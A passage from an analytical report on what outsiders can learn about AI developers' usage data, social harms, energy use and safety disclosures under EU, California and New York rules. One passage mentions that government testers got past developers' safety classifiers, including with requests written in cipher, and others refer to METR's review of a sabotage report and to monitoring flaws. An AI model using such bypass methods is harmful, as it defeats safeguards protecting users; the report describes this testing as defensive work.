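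Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, puts coding at 4.6% of requests, but this leaves out the separate coding tools that many programmers now use. Anthropic publishes a similar series, the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Claude matches conversations to tasks on a US government list of occupations. In the first edition, from early 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up more than a third of conversations. Claude attracted more programmers than ChatGPT did, so neither company's figures describe how people use AI in general.

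Outsiders can't read the private conversations behind these totals, so they can't easily detect sorting errors. If the developer publishes its instructions to the sorting model, outsiders can test them on public collections of chats, but the results may differ on private ones. Changes between releases are a warning sign. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that the share of messages seeking information rose less in the new figures than in earlier data. A different sample, a different sorting method or a real change in what people ask could explain that.

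### Donated conversations

Outside researchers can classify conversations without the developer's help if users share them. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults between July 2025 and June 2026. A language model sorted these into 28 subjects, the largest of which was health, with one conversation in ten.

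Work ranked behind health in the Rutgers data, so it made up less than about a tenth of conversations, whereas OpenAI counts almost a third of requests as work. Both figures can be right because they classify use differently. Rutgers gives each conversation one main subject, so a nurse's question about a drug dose probably counts as health, while OpenAI classifies requests by their purpose. OpenAI also counts requests instead of whole conversations and includes users worldwide. Which figure is relevant depends on what a reader means by using ChatGPT for work.

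The main weakness of donated logs is that the donors chose to take part. People who had asked about private matters may have refused, which would make the true share of health conversations higher. Heavy users may also be scarce in the panel, which averaged only about 52 conversations per adult over the year.

OpenAI could check this by applying the Rutgers categories to all its American users. Health might then lose its narrow lead, but the seasonal pattern in schoolwork questions would almost certainly remain. These questions rise in late August and fall by half over the winter break, as expected if the sorting works. Outsiders don't need the developer's data to study a pattern like that.

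### Payroll records

Payroll records can show whether people lost jobs, which usage data and donated logs cannot. Researchers usually compare employment in occupations that AI could affect a lot with employment in other occupations over the same period. If employment falls by 6% in the first group and rises by 2% in the second, the estimated effect is a loss of 8 percentage points. This estimate assumes that employment in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage, which is a strong assumption when interest rates or earlier overhiring might have hurt software companies more than hospitals.

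Researchers also have to decide which occupations are exposed, often by judging which tasks a model could perform. Mistakes make the effect look smaller. If they misclassified a fifth of the jobs in each group, the 8-point loss in the example would appear as 4.8 points.

Developers' data could change conclusions about AI's effect on employment. OpenAI's data on consumer use of ChatGPT cover 165 activities that people ask it to do, which researchers can match to occupations. But an employer that replaces its support staff with a chatbot would probably buy a business service, which these data leave out. Comparable figures for business customers, by industry and country, would be more useful than more detail about consumers.

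### How common harm is

In 2025 Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, wrote that policymakers and academics had limited information about how people used models and what happened as a result. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a progress report on 13 organisations, finds that the public knows more than ever about AI use and possible effects on the labour market, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

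The assessment covers four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and sharing user feedback. It divides these into 19 activities, according to AIhub's *report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). On usage information, the leading organisations made "significant" progress. The others are rated "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

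The leading companies made only moderate progress on incidents, and the others made limited progress. Companies report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but the public can't tell how common other kinds of misuse are. Partnership on AI also found that companies put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on broader safety concerns.

Incident databases lack the total number of conversations, which an assessor needs to calculate how often incidents occur. The developer has that total but may not know how many incidents there were.

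Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a user in a serious mental health crisis. That would be 50,000 out of 500 million. A program that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag about 45,000 real cases and 500,000 false ones. If the developer published the number of flags, the problem would look about eleven times as common as it is. Unchecked counts like this become less useful as harms get rarer and more serious. To make the figure meaningful, people would have to check a sample of the flagged conversations and a sample of the unflagged ones.

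### People who label data and moderate content

Developers employ people, often through contractors, to label training data and to read or view harmful material so that a model learns to avoid it. Reuel and colleagues describe many of these workers as underpaid and in insecure jobs that can cause psychological harm. Only 15 of the 186 release reports they examined covered this work at all.

The paper's finding of no third-party results makes outside evidence look scarcer than it is. Its search covered evaluations of particular models, but workers' testimony usually concerns a contractor or an online platform, and workers may not even know which model their work is for. The paper cites a 2023 study by Spence and colleagues on the psychological effects of moderation, but that study does not count as an evaluation of any model.

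Testimony can be strong evidence about one workplace. A payslip shows what a worker earned, and several moderators can confirm that they had no counselling after viewing violent images. But testimony can't show whether those conditions are typical, because people with bad experiences may be more willing to speak, while confidentiality agreements and fear of losing work may keep others quiet.

With developers' records of their contractors, the number of workers in each country and what those workers do, outsiders could draw a proper sample and ask about pay and treatment. The answers might show whether the known cases are exceptional or normal. Developers have published warnings about AI's effects on entry-level workers elsewhere but, according to Partnership on AI, have published no research on the risk of abuse among the workers they rely on. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025*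 (2026) argues that workers should help decide what companies disclose. This is sensible because a worker might think to ask how many disturbing images a moderator has to view in an hour, which a software engineer could easily overlook.

### Does companion use make young people lonelier?

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital carried out the largest recent survey on this question. They surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May 28 and August 21, 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*). A third (33%) had used AI as a companion, and they reported more loneliness than the others (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Most of them also had human friends, since 93% of the whole sample reported at least one strong in-person friendship.

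The survey is good evidence that companion use and loneliness go together. With so many respondents, chance would move the 33% by less than a percentage point in a random sample. The definition of use matters more, because "used as a companion" could describe someone who chatted once out of curiosity or someone who talks to the same character every night.

The result does not show that chatbots make anyone lonelier. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely, that chatbots have no effect on this, and that lonely people are more likely to try one:

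| | Use a companion | Don't use one |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 100 | 100 |
| Not lonely | 232 | 568 |
| **Share who are lonely** | **30%** | **15%** |

In this invented example, 33% of people use a companion chatbot, as in the survey, and users are twice as likely to be lonely as non-users. The chatbots could even be reducing loneliness. If they had ended it for 20 of the 100 lonely users, 24% of users would still be lonely, compared with 15% of non-users.

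Another factor, such as not having a trusted adult outside the family, could also lead young people both to lack friendships and to use chatbots. Gallup found that young people without such an adult were more likely to have none of the kinds of friendship it studied, even after allowing for age, gender, country and their relationship with their parents. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell which explanation is right.

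Following the same people over time helps researchers identify causes, because a cause has to come before its effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. This finding is more worrying than one from a single survey, but it doesn't prove that AI companionship lowers well-being. For example, their parents' divorce might lead a teenager to turn to a chatbot in March and withdraw from friends in April.

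Usage records would add accurate data on when and how much people use chatbots, which people remember badly. With users' consent, researchers could match the records to monthly survey answers about loneliness and see whether heavier use comes before loneliness. They could also distinguish people who chat every night from those who tried it once. But one company's records would miss the other apps a person uses, and chat logs don't show whether the user would otherwise have been with friends or watching videos alone.

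Random assignment helps show whether chatbot use causes a change or results from it, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for three weeks. The trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

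The trial is evidence against a large harm from a few weeks of use, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another), and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Three weeks of assigned chatting may also be quite different from a year with a companion the user chose.

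A chatbot's effect on loneliness also depends on what it replaces. Antipov describes an experiment at the University of British Columbia in which conversations with other students reduced loneliness by about 9% and conversations with a chatbot by about 2%. Talking to a chatbot might therefore do no harm if it replaces an evening of scrolling, but might make someone lonelier if it replaces an evening with friends.

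On this evidence, lonely young people are more likely to use AI companions, and companions seem unlikely to cause large average harm within weeks. It is still unknown whether long use makes some of these people lonelier, and an experiment by a developer could change the conclusion. The developer could show a random half of consenting users a reminder to take a break, then survey all participants about loneliness some months later. Suppose the reminder persuades 10% of those who see it to stop using the companion heavily, and average loneliness is 0.02 standard deviations lower in that half than in the other. If the reminder affects loneliness only by reducing use, the effect on the people who cut back is 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 0.2 standard deviations.

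Detecting such a small average difference takes about 78,000 people, 39,000 in each half. Outsiders would struggle to recruit that many. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University had the polling firm YouGov interview 4,268 people to find 1,000 American adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes. At that rate, finding 78,000 would take more than 330,000 interviews, whereas a developer could send the invitations through its app.

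## Obtaining information that developers do not publish

Developers' records contain many of the facts that outside assessors lack. A developer may have a good or bad reason for not publishing them, or may never have been asked for them. The reason affects who could safely see the information. For example, a developer can still give a regulator a chip count that would help a rival.

### Why developers withhold information

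Copyright is a likely reason developers don't disclose their training data. A developer that lists the books it used gives evidence to any author who wants to sue, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The best objection to this secrecy is that it protects the developer at the expense of people who may have a valid claim. Publishing the list might cost a developer some legal fees even if the use was lawful, but authors need the list to find out if it wasn't.

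Competition is a better reason for withholding information. Charnock and colleagues accept that figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or alert rivals to a training run long before the model comes out. But these secrets lose their value over time, so a developer can publish them later. It can also publish a growth rate instead of an amount. A rival would probably gain little from knowing how much energy went into a model that its developer has already replaced.

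Security justifies hiding a safeguard's weak points from the public, but not from everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found several ways to get past them, including requests written in cipher, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

Legal liability gives developers a reason not to keep written records. If a company records a danger and releases the model anyway, the record could become the main evidence against it. However, a court can order the company to hand over internal documents whether or not it has published them, and a record of careful testing can also help the defence. A duty to run certain tests, as well as to report them, would stop a company from protecting itself by not testing.

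Charnock and colleagues do not fully answer the worry about reputation. Confidential reporting keeps bad practices out of the newspapers, but they may still alarm the regulator, which I think is a point in favour of reporting. A developer could also point to a rival's weaker published practices to justify its own, though a legal minimum would limit this.

The cost of disclosure is a weak objection for large companies. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate it, but they expect most of it to come from setting up an inventory of internal models, after which developers can reuse material from their system cards. In 2024, the companies that wrote reports for the Transparency Index published new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. Much of what outsiders lack must therefore be fairly cheap to supply.

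The Regulatory Review's *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* summarises a reply by three Vanderbilt University scholars, Vandenbergh, Thorpe and Gilligan, to some industry advocates' argument that required energy disclosures would slow AI down. The scholars compared four calculators of AI energy use and found that, even with standardised inputs, the highest estimate for the same model was 58 times the lowest. They argue that if developers disclosed real figures, buyers could choose efficient models and developers would compete on efficiency. A university buying access for 40,000 students might use such figures to choose a chatbot, though few individuals would switch to save a fraction of a watt-hour.

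A developer that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they used, in which case the cloud supplier is the right company to ask. Large developers have less excuse for not knowing than small ones, because a customer that spends billions on computing can insist on meter readings in its contract.

### Does IBM's example carry over?

IBM scored 95 points in the Index and disclosed six things that no other company did, which shows that a large company can answer nearly all the questions. But IBM had less to lose than a frontier developer. Its compute figures for Granite 3.3 would not show a rival how to build a frontier model, and details of the safeguards on a weaker model are less useful to attackers. IBM also had more to gain because, like the other two companies in the Index's top three, it sells mainly to businesses, whose lawyers and auditors ask for documents.

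Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

A comparison between direct rivals is more useful. Anthropic disclosed enough to earn every point that OpenAI earned, except those on rewards for finding flaws in its AI and on its policy for keeping and deleting data. It also earned points that OpenAI did not. OpenAI can't easily argue that competition prevents it from publishing what its closest competitor already publishes.

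IBM's example therefore applies well to facts such as the energy used to train an old model, but much less well to current research plans and the details of monitoring systems.

### What the law requires

Five sets of rules matter most, and the public sees little of what they produce.

| Rules | Who reports | What, and to whom | From when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | Technical documentation, on request, to the Commission's AI Office; risk and incident reports for the riskiest models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | A summary of the training data |
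| EU data-centre reporting | Operators of sites with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Yearly energy, water and waste heat figures, to an EU database | September 2024 | National and EU totals |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and serious incidents, to the state's emergency services office | January 2026 | The developer's safety framework |
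| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar summaries and incident reports, to a state office | Set for January 2027 | The developer's safety framework |
| US voluntary framework | Developers that take part | Access to models before release, for the federal government | Ordered in June 2026 | Almost nothing so far |

Under the EU AI Act, developers can meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice or in another way. Those that follow the code fill in a Model Documentation Form and keep it ready for the AI Office. The Office must state a legal basis for requesting any part of the form, can request only what is strictly necessary for its work, and must keep the answers confidential.

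The form includes the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours to two significant figures. That would be precise enough to choose between the outside estimates for Grok 4, which differ twofold. But a developer may enter "N/A" if a cloud or hardware supplier withholds critical data, as long as it says what is missing. xAI may also have more time to comply for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gives August 2027 as the start of enforcement for models already on the market in August 2025.

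For inference, the developer reports the number of calculations in a benchmark task, such as writing 100,000 tokens. An official can work out the model's active size from this, because each token takes about two calculations per active parameter. If the developer reports 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations, the model has

2 × 10<sup>16</sup> ÷ (2 × 100,000) = 10<sup>11</sup>, or 100 billion, active parameters.

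That removes the largest guess from Epoch AI's method for estimating the energy a request uses. Utilisation must still be guessed, and it alone could change the estimate about sixfold. The form has no entry for inference energy or the number of requests, so even the AI Office can't use it to calculate ChatGPT's yearly energy use.

Businesses that build products on a model receive part of the form without asking. That part gives the model's total size only as a wide range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion parameters.

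Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Under the code, these developers report on risks, including how they use the model in their own development work, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel. In November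 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed since.

These powers are strong in law, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three non-profits and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

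Data centre operators in the EU report each site's total energy use and the part used by its computers, along with water use, waste heat and renewable energy. The underlying directive required member states to make operators publish such information, except for trade secrets. But *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) treats every figure for an individual site as commercially confidential.

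Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that the European Commission had adopted its confidentiality clause for data centres almost word for word from Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its proposal. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* quotes DigitalEurope's concern about "access requests from competitors and NGOs". Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach European transparency rules, including the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

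In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a rating scheme that would give each data centre a public label. The first labels are expected in 2027, after two months of scrutiny by the Parliament and the member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, has filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention. In *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), it objects that the labels show efficiency ratios instead of the actual figures the Commission holds.

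The objection is sound, because a common ratio, a site's total energy divided by the energy its computers use, does not show how much power the site draws. At a ratio of 1.2, a site with 1 MW of computers draws 1.2 MW and one with 500 MW draws 600 MW, yet both would get the same rating. A buyer can use such a ratio to compare two cloud services, but a town needs the total in megawatts to decide whether its grid can supply a site.

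California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use internally. They must also give the state confidential quarterly summaries of that internal risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries. Both laws concern catastrophic risk, so officials learn nothing from them about energy use and little about everyday social effects.

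A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare questions how voluntary the framework is, because the government used export controls the same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell which tests officials run or what happens when a model does badly.

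### What regulators still don't receive

| Assessment | What regulators can get | What they don't routinely get |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Training energy, unless a supplier withholds the data; electricity and water use of sites in the EU | **Energy per request; number of requests; AI's share of a mixed site's electricity** |
| Safety | Risk reports, incident reports and, in the EU, access to test the model | **Independent checks of most reports; incidents that the developer missed** |
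| Social impact | Origin of training data; serious incidents | **Who uses a system, how much and for what; pay and conditions of data workers; how common harms are** |

The AI Office can request more information when it investigates a developer, so it could in principle obtain some of the items in the last column. But it has to know what to ask for, and it has no obvious reason to request usage statistics when checking technical documentation. The EU's site figures also leave out data centres outside the EU, such as Colossus in Memphis.

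Unpublished information is harder to obtain on social impact than on energy use or safety. Developers could also share more about social impact than about the other two without helping attackers, because figures such as the number of people who use a chatbot for medical advice don't reveal how to break its safeguards.

### Access by agreement

Outsiders who can't rely on a legal duty to disclose can negotiate for access. Evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements get the deepest access. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its pilot study of AI agents inside those companies. Charnock and colleagues call the study the first assessment of internal use to cover several companies.

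For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR saw existing internal documents and could ask staff questions in writing and in conversation. Questions help because the first set of documents may be incomplete, as METR found at OpenAI. In return for access, the evaluator usually lets the company check the text before publication and remove secrets. The agreement should specify who decides what counts as a secret. If the company can remove a passage merely because it is embarrassing, readers can learn little from the fact that it was removed.

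Some developers give researchers credits for free or cheap use of their models. The credits let a university run thousands of trials that it couldn't otherwise afford, but the researchers usually see only what a paying customer sees. They can normally publish what they find. However, the developer chooses which projects to support, and a team that depends on credits may hesitate to criticise the company that supplies them.

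European law offers a stronger model for access to usage data. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers approved by a national regulator can request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and make their results free to the public. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it doesn't choose the researchers. These rules apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it as a very large platform or search engine.

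Approved researchers with this kind of access to chatbot records could sort the conversations themselves and compare their results with the developer's. Each request needs approval, which takes time, and users' privacy would limit what anyone could publish about individual conversations.

Testers who work without permission need protection more than access, because they could lose their accounts and be sued. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor", a rule that protects outsiders who test in good faith. The rule could require testers to leave other users' data alone and give the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

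A safe harbour that protects researchers from lawsuits is of little use if the company can still close their accounts, and a company can withdraw a promise that exists only in its own policy. Even a good safe harbour wouldn't give researchers access to company records, but it would make black-box tests safer to run and publish, which would help most with subjects such as bias and bad medical advice. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear legal protection for whistleblowers to bring out information that only staff have.

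### Is private disclosure enough?

Regulators and evaluators can act on information that would be dangerous or unfair to publish, which is a reason to tell only them. An official who learns that a monitoring system has a flaw can demand that the developer fix it. Developers may also answer more frankly in private.

The main objection is that nobody else can check the result, and EU data-centre reporting suggests this is a problem in practice. By April 2026 only 36% of eligible sites, about 770, had reported, and the Commission considered 80% of the data reliable. If the unreliable data are spread evenly, the Commission has reliable figures for about 29% of eligible sites. A grid company or local council could spot an implausible figure for a site it knows well, but neither can see the data.

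According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission fears that operators would stop reporting if it published figures for each site. That might happen, but almost two-thirds of operators had failed to report despite a guarantee of confidentiality. Fines for not reporting would address the problem more directly.

Private disclosure can also leave out the people who need the information most. De Vries-Gao, who has to estimate some figures that the Commission holds, told Schmidt and Joyner that researchers "have to bend over backward to come up with any numbers".

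Developers have more reason to withhold information about safety, because more of it would be dangerous to publish. METR's review of Anthropic's private report shows that confidential access can give the public a useful second opinion, although readers still had to take the evidence about monitoring on trust. I would trust a private review more if several evaluators with different funders could see the same material.

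A rule that all data-centre figures be published, or that all be kept confidential, is hard to defend. Kristina Irion, an information law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, thinks officials should decide case by case which figures deserve protection. This would take more work than declaring everything confidential, but officials could reduce it by listing figures that are public by default, such as yearly electricity and water use, and making operators argue for exceptions.

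As a compromise, developers could publish totals, but these have to be relevant to the decision being made. A national figure for data-centre electricity helps a climate ministry but not a village next to one site. A chatbot's yearly electricity use and number of requests would be enough to calculate its mean energy per request, without revealing the model's size or hardware. The developer might object that rivals could estimate its costs, so rounded figures published after a six-month delay might be easier to obtain.

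California will test this approach for safety incidents from January 2027, when SB 53 starts requiring the state to publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information on the incidents reported to it. These reports could show whether serious incidents are becoming more common. But few developers are large enough for the law's main duties to apply to them, so a detailed description could identify the company. To avoid this, officials may remove details that would help others prevent similar incidents.

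Delayed publication works better for information that becomes less sensitive but stays useful. A figure for the energy used to train a model can still help check outside estimates long after rivals have lost interest in it. A developer could also publish a weakness in its monitoring after fixing it, so that others can check their own systems for it. Delay is a poor solution for safety test results, but developers can publish these at once and withhold only the dangerous details.
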